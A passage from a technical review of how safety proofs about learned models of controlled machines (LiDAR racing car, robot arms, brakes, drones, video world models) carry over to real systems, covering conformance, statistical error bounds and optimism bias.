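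Ivanov and colleagues confirmed the cause by deleting five random rays near the turn in simulation. Two DDPG controllers that were safe in 0 and 4 of their 10 uncovered real runs were safe in 24% and 51% of these simulated runs. Two TD3 controllers, each safe in 9 of 10 real runs, were safe in 75% and 83%. The DDPG controllers therefore did worse than the TD3 controllers in simulation, as they had in the real corridor. Ivanov and colleagues then tried to train a controller that could cope with missing rays, but failed with the algorithms they had.

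### Were the easily verified controllers more robust?

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a controller that needs narrower slices is less robust to input disturbances, and note that some such controllers also drove badly in the real corridor. A plausible explanation is that when a network's steering changes sharply with small changes in its input, the verifier's bounds widen quickly, and a false reading may also throw the car off course.

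The results in the table fit the idea that ease of verification predicts robustness, but they fit just as well with TD3 simply producing better controllers than DDPG. In the uncovered corridor, controllers verified with 0.5-centimetre slices were safe in 52 of 70 runs, those that needed 0.2-centimetre slices in 12 of 30, and those without a proof in 8 of 20. However, the first group contains all six TD3 controllers, which were safe in 50 of 60 runs, and only one DDPG controller, which was safe in 2 of 10. That is a lower rate than in either of the other two groups, where every controller was trained with DDPG.

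Verification with wide slices shows that the controller behaves well when its inputs vary slightly, but this is weak evidence of how it will respond to large jumps. A lost reflection, for example, can change a reading from 1 metre to the scanner's limit of 5 metres.

Ivanov and colleagues also write that in the covered corridor, verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance". The table supports a weaker claim. Unverified controllers did just as well there, so verification didn't distinguish good controllers from bad ones. The covered runs do indicate that the model was nearly accurate for that corridor, and a controller that drives well in a nearly accurate model will usually drive well in reality, verified or not.

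### A model learned from the crashes

The real runs also produced recordings of the scanner's readings. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues, including Ivanov, used recordings from 115 of these drives to add the missing reflections to the model.

Waite and colleagues kept the geometric LiDAR model and trained a neural network to correct it. The network takes the car's position and heading and the scan predicted by the geometric model, and classifies each ray as lost or not lost. The corrected model sets lost rays to the maximum range and keeps the predicted values for the others. The researchers chose this yes-or-no design because the output of an ordinary neural network varies continuously. To imitate a reading that jumps from 1 metre to 5, such a network would also have to produce every value in between. The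 real scanner never reports those values, but the verifier would have to consider them all.

Nobody had recorded the car's position during the drives, so the team estimated it from the scans, using the original car and LiDAR models. They marked a ray as lost if it differed from the geometric prediction by more than a threshold. Their largest network labelled every ray correctly in every recorded scan, but it was too big for the verifier. The smaller network they used in the proof labelled every ray correctly in 87% of the scans.

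They tested this network by simulating four of the original controllers with it and comparing the share of safe runs in simulation with the share in real runs in the uncovered corridor.

| Controller | Proved safe in 2020 | Safe in real runs | Safe in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, no. 3 | no | 80% | 88% |
| TD3, 64, no. 2 | yes | 90% | 92% |
| TD3, 128, no. 2 | yes | 90% | 98% |
| DDPG, 128, no. 3 | no | 0% | 29% |

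Waite and colleagues call the numbers very close and conclude that the model is a good approximation for verification. It is much better than a model without reflections, in which the verified controllers never crash. But all four controllers look safer in simulation than they were in reality. The last one crashed in all ten real runs, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its true safety rate were 29%. For the third controller, the 90% matches the preprint, but the published table has 5 safe runs out of 10. If the published figure is right, the simulation greatly overstates that controller's safety.

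The comparison is also less independent than it appears, because the team trained the noise model on all their drives and kept none back for testing. They argue that it is still a partial test, because the simulated cars stray somewhat from the recorded paths. A controller's steering on a modelled scan was close on average to its steering on the real one, but at worst the two differed by 30 degrees, the full steering range.

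For the new proof, Waite and colleagues added a denoiser, a small network meant to restore the lost readings before the scan reaches the controller. They proved that with the denoiser and the second controller in the table, the car safely takes the right-hand turn from anywhere in the same 20-centimetre strip, even with the learned reflections. The verifier had to split the problem into 8,236 pieces and needed about three hours for each, for a total of 2.8 years of processor time. The original proof for this controller took roughly 1/270 as much.

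The new proof removes a false assumption, but only for one corridor, because the network learned where that corridor's shiny surfaces are. The team planned to test the repaired system on a real platform later, so the 2023 results don't show whether the new proof predicts real driving better than the old one did. A few more drives would hardly reveal an improvement, because the controller they chose had already been safe in nine of ten runs with the surfaces uncovered and no denoiser.

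Two later studies of the racing car used simulation instead of the real corridor. Ivanov, working with other colleagues, verified a controller for any track made up of five kinds of segment and validated the method on a simulated car. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) included the fault that the real runs had exposed among its test conditions, with three and five LiDAR rays missing.

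### Later tests on hardware

Few researchers have verified a controller against a learned model of the system it controls and then tried it on a real machine. One example is *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, in which a Kuka robot arm pushes a T-shaped block toward a goal. About ten times a second, the planner predicts the block's motion with a neural network and computes a reachable set around the planned path. The hardware evidence is a demonstration run that the researchers call qualitative. It shows that the calculation is fast enough for a real arm, but one successful run isn't enough to estimate how often the block would leave the predicted set.

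*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) provides more hardware evidence, but the model used for verification was a conventional physics simulator. The paper compares two kinds of assurance on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). The first was a mathematical certificate for a simple controller, covering a region of starting states. It relies on a linear approximation of the machine that omits all nonlinear effects and disturbances.

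The second kind was statistical. Curcio and colleagues trained neural controllers in simulation and tested them from randomly drawn starting states. If a controller passed, they enlarged the region of starting states, then trained the controller further and retested it. A pass meant 99% confidence that the controller fails in at most 1% of cases drawn from the region. About 459 runs without a failure would be enough for such a claim, because a controller that fails 1% of the time would pass all 459 just under 1% of the time. The final regions were about 6 times as large as the certified one for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor.

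Before flying the real drone, Curcio and colleagues tested the certified controller and two neural ones in a detailed simulator that the manufacturer had set up to resemble it. All three did about equally well. On the real drone, the certified controller was slower than the others, and it failed when a powerful fan blew across the course. The neural controller trained with noise followed the course most accurately both with and without the fan. Even the detailed simulator had not revealed these differences. The certificate was still mathematically correct, because it never covered the fan or the errors of the linear approximation. As in the corridor, the weaker-sounding guarantee about a richer model was more useful than the stronger one about a poorer model.

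Curcio and colleagues also propose using the size of the verified region to measure how ready a controller is for real use. To support this, they compare controllers from the first and last rounds of training. An early cart-pole controller failed to balance the pole, and neither of the early quadrotor controllers completed the course in the detailed simulator. But the later controllers had also trained for longer and on harder starting states, so the comparison can't separate the effect of this extra training from any link between region size and readiness. None of the controllers tested on hardware had failed verification, so those tests can't show whether passing makes a difference.

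### Failures that real runs miss

Ten real runs can expose a common failure, but they provide little evidence about a rare one. A controller that crashes in a quarter of its runs still has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a crash. An engineer needs about 300 runs without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 1%, and about three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. Engineers can learn more from each run by checking whether the recorded states stayed within the model's predictions, which is the idea behind conformance testing.

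Repeating a test doesn't show how a controller behaves under conditions the test leaves out. The first DDPG controller was safe in 9 of 10 runs in the covered corridor, the same score as half of the twelve controllers. Without the covers, it crashed in all 10. If Ivanov and colleagues had tested only in the covered corridor, they would have missed this failure.

Formal analysis can find some of the failures that trial runs miss. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied neural networks that control a car's speed behind another car on a motorway. KeYmaera X is a program for proving theorems about systems that combine software with continuous motion. With it, they proved that a car never hits the one in front if it obeys certain rules, however long the trip. The central rule concerns stopping distance. Let the rear car be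 at *x*₁ with speed *v*₁, and let *b* be the braking it can always count on. Let the front car be at *x*₂ with speed *v*₂, and let *B* be the hardest it can brake. If *ℓ* is the length of a car, the rule is

*x*₁ + *v*₁²/(2*b*) + *ℓ* < *x*₂ + *v*₂²/(2*B*).

In words, if both cars brake now, the rear one must stop more than a car's length behind the front one. Another term accounts for the distance covered before the controller can next react.

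A second program then searched for situations in which a network breaks the rules. Prebet and colleagues report that their two networks had performed flawlessly in simulation. For the first network, the search found 14,917 regions of counterexamples, and simulated drives from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. The simulated drivers seldom braked hard, so the network had not learned to allow for it. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives. When a monitor derived from the proof overrode unsafe commands, the car had no crashes in the same test.

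The second network was trained with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test drives behind a hard-braking car without a crash. By the calculation above, that is good evidence for a crash rate below about 0.3% from starting positions drawn the same way. But the search found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and drives from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. The search covered every position that the model allows, while the test drives had not started in those regions. A thousand drives on a real road could have missed them too.

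The study used no real cars, and its model was hand-written, so the search could not reveal anything the model left out. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator did not match its own written specification. In the default setting, the "brake" command only lowered the target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. In 221 of the simulated drives, the car crashed even though it braked fully from a position where the proof rules out a crash. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps. Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct in these cases, but they acknowledge that when a model and a simulator differ, the model is not always right.

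## How is a bound on model error obtained, and what does it guarantee?

A proof about a model carries over to a machine only if something limits how far the two can differ. A worst-case bound holds for every behaviour, as long as certain assumptions about the machine are true. A statistical bound holds for a stated share of behaviours that resemble the recorded ones. With either kind, the engineer has to account for small prediction errors that can grow over time.

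### How errors build up from step to step

Suppose a model predicts the next state of the closed loop from the current one, and each prediction is off by at most *e*. After one step, the model and the real system are at most *e* apart. The model therefore begins its second prediction from a slightly wrong state. Let *L* be the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states. The existing gap becomes at most *Le*, and the second prediction adds up to another *e*. After *N* steps,

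error ≤ *e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴺ⁻¹) = *e*(*L*ᴺ − 1)/(*L* − 1).

If *L* is exactly 1, the sum is simply *Ne*. With *e* = 0.01, the results are:

| *L* | Bound after 50 steps | Bound after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | about 5 × 10¹⁹ |

When *L* is below 1, the bound never exceeds *e*/(1 − *L*), however long the system runs. If *L* is above 1, the bound soon becomes useless, even for a very accurate model. A good feedback controller can bring *L* below 1 because it measures the state at every step and pushes the system back toward its target, which also shrinks any gap caused by earlier errors. This is a large part of why engineers can use imperfect models to give guarantees for controlled machines.

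The earlier example of the car and the wall shows what happens with and without this correction. Before the car reaches the one-metre mark, the controller halves the remaining distance at each step, so *L* is 0.5. The real car moves an extra 0.3 metres per step, so the formula limits its distance from the predicted position to 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 metres. The gap was 0.3 metres after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.525 after three. But by the third step the real car had passed the mark, where the controller commands no movement, so nothing corrected the gap and it kept growing until the car hit the wall.

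If the controller also reverses the car whenever it is past the mark, again by half the distance, *L* is 0.5 everywhere and the gap stays below 0.6 metres. Since the modelled car never comes closer than 1 metre to the wall, the real one never comes closer than 0.4 metres. An engineer who knew the 0.3-metre limit could have proved this in advance.

Training can also keep *L* small. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) penalise a neural surrogate during training if it turns small differences in input into overly large differences in output, because its errors could otherwise grow until the bounds are trivial. Their surrogate also predicts a whole trajectory at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next, so errors don't compound. Training takes longer as a result.

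An engineer can compute a limit on *L* from the model alone. But *e* bounds the difference between the model and reality, and it has to hold at every state the real system visits. Measurements aren't enough to establish it, because the error may be larger between the measured points, so the engineer also has to assume a limit on how quickly the error changes. For example, if the error can change by at most 0.1 per metre and there is a measurement every 10 centimetres, then the error anywhere is at most 0.005 above the largest measured one.

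This works for simple systems, but a drone model with 12 state variables would need a trillion measurements for a grid with only ten values per variable. The smoothness assumption may also be false. The jumps in the racing car's scanner readings, for example, would have exceeded any modest limit on the rate of change.

### Widening the model until it contains the measurements

Engineers can make the model less precise until it agrees with all the recordings, instead of assuming a value for *e*. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes how to do this automatically. It defines a test case as a planned starting state and sequence of inputs. A model is reachset-conformant if, for every possible test case and at every time step, its reachable set contains every output the real system could produce. This is the condition needed to transfer safety properties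 from the model to the real system.

The method begins with a model that predicts a single trajectory. The engineer adds uncertain quantities to the model, such as a disturbance to the speed, noise in the sensor or an error in the starting position, and gives each an adjustable range. An optimisation program then looks for the ranges that give the smallest reachable sets that still contain every measurement. In the wall example, a single run recorded on the slope would force the range for "extra movement per step" to include values near 0.3 metres, and the verifier would reject the original controller.

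Lützow and Althoff point out that a finite number of samples can only check conformance, not prove it in general. However many measurements fall inside the reachable set, the next one could fall outside it and show that the model is wrong.

The verifier must also be at least as loose as the calculation used to fit the model. Reachable sets for complicated models are over-approximations, so a measurement may lie inside one only because the calculation was loose. If the engineer later verifies the controller with a tighter calculation, that measurement may fall outside the set, and the safety result may no longer carry over to the real system. The improvements in verifiers described earlier could therefore undermine a model fitted with an older tool.

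Reachset conformance is also a fairly weak relation. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) illustrates this with a pendulum at rest that receives one small push, either left or right. In the model, the pendulum is on the same side, left or right, at both of the next two steps. A real pendulum that moved from left to right would still pass the check, because each of its positions lies in the reachable set for that step. A proof that the model's pendulum never changes sides would then not hold for the real one.

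Trace conformance rules this out by requiring the model to reproduce each measured sequence as a whole. Simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the internal states as well. In tests by Lützow and colleagues, a pendulum model fitted only for reachset conformance contained the outputs of about 99% of new runs but reproduced none of the sequences. Reachset conformance, the weaker relation, is enough for avoiding collisions. A requirement about the order of events needs a stronger relation, and the model's ranges usually have to be wider to satisfy that relation.

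### What a finite number of runs can guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded errors into a bound with a stated probability. It needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model. For a controlled system it works as follows:

1. Train the model and then leave it unchanged.
2. Record *n* new runs, called calibration trajectories. Give each run a score, such as the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any time during the run.
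3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. Choose an acceptable failure rate *ε* and take the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. This score is the quantile.
4. Widen the model's reachable set by the quantile at every step.

The next run will then stay inside the widened set with probability at least 1 − *ε*. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. The new run's score is therefore equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With 99 calibration runs and a failure rate of 5%, the quantile is the 95th-lowest calibration score, and the new run has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 of 100.

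If the position in step 3 is greater than *n*, no score has that position, so there is no bound. A 99.9% bound needs at least 999 calibration trajectories, and a bound with a one-in-a-million chance of failure needs at least 999,999. Cutting each trajectory into many pieces doesn't help because its successive states depend on each other, so Hashemi and colleagues treat each whole trajectory as one data point.

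The probability in the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With exactly 999 trajectories, the bound has about a 37% chance of covering less than 99.9% of future runs. Coverage varies less from one calibration set to another when there are more trajectories.

The bound also averages over conditions. Suppose it rains on 1% of days, and the calibration runs include rain in that proportion. A 99% bound can be correct even if the car leaves the predicted set every time it rains. Anyone driving in the rain would want to know that, but they couldn't learn it from the overall figure.

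Lützow and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for models with several adjustable ranges. If the program fits *d* ranges to *n* test cases, the expected share of new test cases that the model covers is at least

1 − *d*/(*n* + 1).

With one range, this gives the same 999 test cases for 99.9%. With five, as in the pendulum model, it gives 4,999. A stronger version also limits the chance of drawing an unrepresentative data set. With 500 recorded runs of the pendulum, the model covers at least 95% of new runs, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the data were misleading. Raising the 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

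The stronger bound was tested in simulation by fitting 2,400 pendulum models to separately drawn data sets. At a confidence level of 99%, up to 24 models could have fallen short of their guaranteed coverage, and only five did. In a second test, on recordings of a real industrial robot with seven ranges and 200 test cases, the formula guarantees 96.5% coverage on average, and a model fitted for trace conformance covered about 98% of the test cases held back. Each test case was a short window cut at random from one of the same 34 recorded movements, so the result is good evidence about other moments in those movements but weaker evidence about movements the robot had never made.

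### Building a model from conformant parts

Engineers can rarely record thousands of runs of a whole aircraft, but they may be able to test its parts separately. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) prove that reachset conformance is preserved when parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. If each part's model contains everything the part can do, the connected model contains everything the whole system can do. Different teams can therefore build the models at different times, although the combined model is usually looser than one fitted to the whole system.

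The statistical guarantee carries over too, with *d* now counting the ranges in all the parts. But each part's test data must be exchangeable with the data from its operation in the finished system. A pump tested on a bench at steady pressure may receive different commands once a controller is attached.

Lützow and colleagues tried the method on a car brake mounted on a test bench. They recorded eight stops from the equivalent of 100 kilometres per hour, with the brake cold or warm, wet or dry, and in one case corroded after being soaked and then stored for several days. They used six of the recordings to fit a single model with six ranges. Its reachable sets contained every measurement, including those from the two recordings held back.

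They then treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a small neural network to predict its pressure. They added uncertainty ranges to the network's internal constants and output, and widened them until the reachable sets contained all eight pressure recordings. They connected this surrogate to a separate model of friction, and the combined model's reachable sets contained the measured braking torques. This shows that engineers can make a neural surrogate conformant in the same way as a hand-written model.

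So far, though, the brake example provides very little safety guarantee. With six ranges and six recordings, the formula gives an expected coverage of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The combined neural model has 21 ranges and eight recordings, so the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee for that model would take 2,099 recordings. The team also trained the network on the same eight recordings they used to set its ranges, although their procedure calls for a separate data set. They acknowledge that useful guarantees would need many more test cases, with more varied conditions and commands.

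### Allowing for a difference between test and use

Engineers often calibrate on a simulator because simulated runs are easy to generate. Real runs come from a different distribution, which breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee requires. Hashemi and colleagues restore the guarantee when engineers can state how large the difference is.

One measure they allow is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between simulation and reality is at most *τ*, an event with a 5% chance in simulation has at most a 5% + *τ* chance in reality. So if *τ* is 0.15, a set that contains 95% of simulated runs contains at least 80% of real ones. To guarantee a higher share, the engineer has to calibrate at a stricter level, which widens the set. Even a set that contains every possible simulated run could miss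 a share *τ* of real runs, so no amount of simulated data can guarantee a failure rate of *τ* or less.

The procedure trains a surrogate on simulated trajectories, computes its reachable set with a neural network verifier, and widens the set by the calibrated quantile of the error scores. Each run's score is its largest scaled error over all variables and times. An earlier method bounded each variable at each time separately and added up the failure probabilities. For a 12-variable drone over 100 time steps, that method would have needed 1,200 bounds and at least 24 million calibration runs for a 99.99% guarantee. With a single score per run, about 10,000 runs are enough.

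Hashemi and colleagues tested the allowance for shift by changing the noise in their simulators so that disturbances were 34% to 48% larger than in the calibration runs. The table gives the share of shifted runs whose error stayed within the calibrated bound.

| System | Shift allowed for | Guaranteed | With the allowance | Ignoring the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
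| Drone | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

In all three cases, the guarantee held only with the allowance for the shift. The drone's final reachable sets were so loose that they contained every test run with or without the allowance. The oscillator's sets were tighter, and without the allowance they contained only 56.5% of the runs.

These experiments confirm the mathematics, but the "real" systems were simulators too. Hashemi and colleagues set the size of the shift themselves and checked it by comparing 300,000 trajectories from each version. An engineer with 300,000 real trajectories could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need the allowance. With only a few real runs, the estimate of *τ* would be too rough to be much use when the target is a failure rate of one in a thousand. An ordinary change can also weaken the guarantee substantially.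 In the experiments, disturbances about a third larger than expected lowered it by 15 percentage points.

### Calibrated bounds for learned controllers

The methods so far take the controller as given. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCORS, a method that trains the controller and the surrogate together, so that the controller earns a high reward while staying in regions where a proof is possible. During training, ReCORS repeatedly gathers new runs with the latest controller, updates the surrogate, and penalises wide error bounds and predicted sets that come close to unsafe states.

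The final guarantee combines two sources of evidence. First, 1,000 calibration runs set error bounds that a run should stay within 90% of the time. A verifier then takes 2,000 new starting states and checks for how many of them the widened reachable set avoids every unsafe state. If *s* is that share and *N* is the number of starting states, Ma and colleagues put the probability of safety at no less than

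(*s* − √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*N*))) × (1 − *α*) × (1 − *δ*),

where *α* is the 10% failure rate from calibration and *δ*, set to 5%, allows for an unlucky draw of starting states. Even if the verifier clears all 2,000 starts, the result is only about 83%. Most of the loss comes from the choice of *α*, and a lower value would mean wider error bounds and fewer cleared starts.

The formula assumes that the 90% holds for each individual starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. This flaw is fairly harmless, because adding the chance of an uncleared start to the chance of leaving the error bounds removes the need for the assumption and only replaces *s*(1 − *α*) with the slightly smaller *s* − *α*.

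Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other training methods in seven simulated settings, including a cart-pole, lane following and drones. On the cart-pole, none of the other methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50. In the drone tests, some other methods matched its guarantees by teaching the drone to stay almost still. ReCORS was the only method that combined strong guarantees with good performance. Some others earned more reward in certain settings but were much less safe.

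An 83% ceiling over a few dozen steps is far from acceptable for a passenger vehicle. The method can produce stricter guarantees with more calibration runs and a more accurate surrogate, and the runs, at least, are easy to generate in a simulator.

### A chance of model error at every step

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains a formula for turning a small chance of model error into a guarantee over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, and the system is safe whenever the model is right, then it stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least

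(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Here *e* is a probability, unlike the distance in the first formula. The model is right at a given step if what actually happens is among the possibilities it allows. The steps don't have to be independent, but the limit on *e* must hold at each step regardless of what happened earlier. If it holds only on average, the guarantee falls to 1 − *ne*.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. If a model is wrong once in a thousand steps, the formula gives a guarantee of only 37% over 1,000 steps. To keep the guarantee at 99% over 10,000 steps, *e* has to be about one in a million. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes.

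A long record without errors could provide such an *e*. By the same arithmetic as for crash-free runs, 95% confidence that the error rate is below *e* requires about 3/*e* independent steps without an error. A 99% guarantee over *n* steps requires *e* to be about 0.01/*n*, so the record must be about 300*n* steps long. Whatever the system or the length of a step, the error-free record must therefore last about 300 times as long as the period it is meant to guarantee, or about 300 years for one year of operation. A manufacturer could run 300 machines for a year instead, but they would all share that year's weather, software and users, so their errors might not be independent.

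Knowing how a system works can sometimes replace a long record. Brake engineers can get *e* by combining known failure rates for components, but that value is only as reliable as the list of causes behind it. The racing car's LiDAR model omitted lost reflections, which recurred every time the car passed the same shiny surfaces rather than at some small random rate.

The formula can also be far too pessimistic, because it counts every model error as a disaster. The later noise model for the racing car got every ray right in 87% of the recorded scans. The proof covered seven seconds, or 70 scans, so the formula gives a safety probability of 0.87 to the power of 70, or about 0.006%. But the controller in that proof was safe in nine of its ten real runs in the uncovered corridor. Most wrong scans did no harm, presumably because the next scan let the controller correct its steering. An analysis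 that includes this correction, as the formula with *L* does, can allow for frequent small errors. Counting every error as a disaster is closer to correct for errors that feedback can't undo, such as a leaked password or a released pathogen.

### What happens when the controller changes

In the brake study, the team doubled one setting of the pressure controller and recorded another stop. The pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it left the reachable set of the old model. One new recording was enough to update the ranges so that the sets contained that recording. But Lützow and colleagues state that after a design change, the statistical guarantee does not hold until enough new measurements are available. They suggest widening the ranges in the meantime by a margin based on engineering judgement.

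In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) recorded 33 minutes of movement on a real robot arm with six joints and treated every sampling instant as the start of a new test case. This gave 497,880 test cases per joint, but they overlap so heavily that they carry much less information than that many separate runs would. The team then fitted six models of different complexity. They could make all six conformant, because they gave wider ranges to any model that left something out.

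Some of the models left out delay. On the real arm, each command is delayed 4 milliseconds before it is sent, and each measurement is delayed about as long on the way back. The delay hardly mattered in the recordings, which came from a gentle, hand-tuned controller. Liu and colleagues then had a program choose the controller settings that minimized tracking error in each model. The setting that determines how forcefully the first joint corrects its errors had been 20 in the recordings. The program raised it to 100 in the simplest model but chose 19 in the most complete model, which included the delay.

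The settings chosen using models without delay made the real arm unstable. Those models had contained all the data, but the new controller produced behaviour that the data didn't include. With the most complete model, the arm stayed inside the predicted sets on the first attempt.

Liu and colleagues recommend that the engineer repeatedly fit the models, design a controller for each, run it on the robot and add the new recordings to the data. Along the way, the engineer discards models that no longer yield a workable controller, and stops when a new run stays within the predicted sets. This requires a machine that can withstand a bad controller, and Liu and colleagues warn that testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator.

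All the bounds in this section hold only if the system in use resembles the system that produced the data. The starting states, inputs and surroundings have to be similar, and so does the policy, because it determines which states the system visits. Lützow and colleagues state that their guarantees don't hold under changed operating conditions. A bound can allow for a shift in these conditions, but only if someone can justify the size of the shift. The requirement for similarity is hardest to meet when an optimiser is free to search for policies that do well because of the model's errors, or when nobody can say what the test cases for a domain would be.

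## Do learned world models tend to predict success where reality brings failure?

An error bound limits the size of a model's errors, but their direction also matters for safety. A pessimistic model predicts failures that wouldn't happen, so an engineer who trusts it rejects some good controllers or makes a car brake earlier than necessary. An optimistic model predicts success when the real system would fail, so the engineer approves a controller that crashes.

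Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between wrongly predicting failure and wrongly predicting success. Suppose an engineer has 100 driving plans, of which 90 are safe and 10 end in a crash. One model correctly predicts all 10 crashes but also predicts a crash for 5 of the safe plans. Another correctly predicts that the 90 safe plans are safe but also predicts a safe drive for 5 of the plans that crash. Both models are 95% accurate. If the engineer approves every plan predicted to be safe, the first model leads to 85 approvals, all of them safe, while the second leads to 95, including 5 that end in a crash.

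An optimistic model also undermines verification, because it leaves out some of the failures that the proof is supposed to rule out, so the verifier can't find them.

Much of the evidence comes from robotics, where researchers use video world models to evaluate policies. Such a model takes a picture of a scene and a sequence of robot commands, and generates a video of the predicted result. A person or another AI system then judges from the video whether the robot completed its task. These are level 1 world models, used for estimates rather than proofs, but they cover far more situations than a surrogate for one corridor or runway. "Failure" in these studies mostly means an unfinished task, such as a dropped apple, rather than harm to anyone.

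### Altering the commands so that the robot should fail

In *MIRABENCH*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define optimism bias as the probability that a generated video shows success when the commands would really lead to failure. To estimate it, they altered commands from successful recordings in one of six ways. One was to cut the hand's commands to 2% of their normal size while the robot was carrying an object, which should make the robot drop it.

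Annotators compared about 30 altered clips per model with the clips generated from the original commands, and judged whether each altered clip still showed the robot succeeding. For DreamDojo-2B, a robot world model, 83.3% of the altered clips differed little or not at all from the originals, and 60% showed a false success. The figures were 62.1% and 37.9% for Happy Horse, a commercial video generator, and 3.4% and 0% for Wan2.1, a general video generator with no robot training.

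The 83.3% is not strictly a rate of optimism, though the 60% is closer to one. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) separates optimism from failure insensitivity, where a model's predictions don't distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail. A model that rates every plan at 0.3 out of 1 is insensitive without being optimistic. So is a video model that shows the robot fumbling under both sets of commands.

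The three models also faced different tests. DreamDojo received altered motor commands and had to predict from them that the object would fall. The other two received a sentence describing the mishap. Yang and colleagues tested one model, Cosmos-GR1, with both kinds of input. An automated judge found that its altered clips differed clearly from the original in 15.4% of cases with motor commands and 30.8% with text. Part of Wan2.1's advantage over DreamDojo therefore probably comes from the easier input. Some of the text descriptions also don't describe a failure. In one, the robot holds an apple awkwardly and then places it on the shelf, so a model that followed the description would show a success.

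The paper also assumes that every alteration causes failure, although a robot that closes its hand half as far might still hold some objects. Its table for the pilot study gives bias rates of 23.3% for DreamDojo-2B and 50% for Wan2.1, which reverses their order. The study is decent evidence that false success can be common, but a poor basis for ranking these models.

A larger automated comparison covered twelve model configurations, and in nine of them, fewer than half of the altered clips differed clearly from the originals. This again measures insensitivity more than optimism.

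### Comparing predictions with known outcomes

In *DreamTrue* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested world models' predictions against runs whose outcomes they knew. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks in a simulator, and 144 of the 240 runs failed. The researchers gave the commands from each run to two world models, their own DreamTrue and the earlier Ctrl-World. Annotators judged whether each resulting video showed success, without knowing which model had produced it.

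| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successful runs shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Average error in success rates | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Average error, counting direction | +5.42 points | +0.42 points |

Ctrl-World tended to err by predicting success, and its videos often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Of the 109 runs it showed as successful, 24% had actually failed. The share was 12% for the runs that DreamTrue showed as successful. DreamTrue's training data included recordings from the same simulator, which may explain part of the difference.

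The last row of the table shows that even a signed average error can hide optimism. DreamTrue's error is only +0.42 points because its 12 false successes nearly cancel its 11 false failures. A safety engineer needs to know the share of real failures that the model shows as successes, which is still 8% for DreamTrue.

### Why the errors lean toward success

One likely cause is that the training data contain few failures, such as missed grasps or slipping objects, because most robot recordings are demonstrations by people who completed the task.

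*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) tested this explanation fairly directly. It trained one copy of a video model on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of robot play. During play, the robot attempted a stream of computer-generated tasks without supervision and often failed. Prediction error was measured as visual difference from the real video. The two models' errors were within about 2% of each other on successful interactions, but the model trained on play had about 18% less error on missed grasps and 13% less on slips. False success was the most common error among the models trained on human-collected data.

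Further training on successes can make the problem worse. After developers trained DreamDojo-2B further on demonstrations from one type of robot, the share of unaltered clips that showed a completed task rose from 14% to 92%. But the share of altered clips that differed clearly from the originals fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The 48.7% figure may overstate how well the earlier model responded to the alterations, since a model that rarely gets the task right may produce clips that differ for unrelated reasons.

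The second likely cause is that models follow the usual course of a task more than the commands they receive. Yang and colleagues express this hypothesis as a product:

*P*(video | picture, commands) ∝ *P*₁(video | picture) × *P*₂(video | picture, commands).

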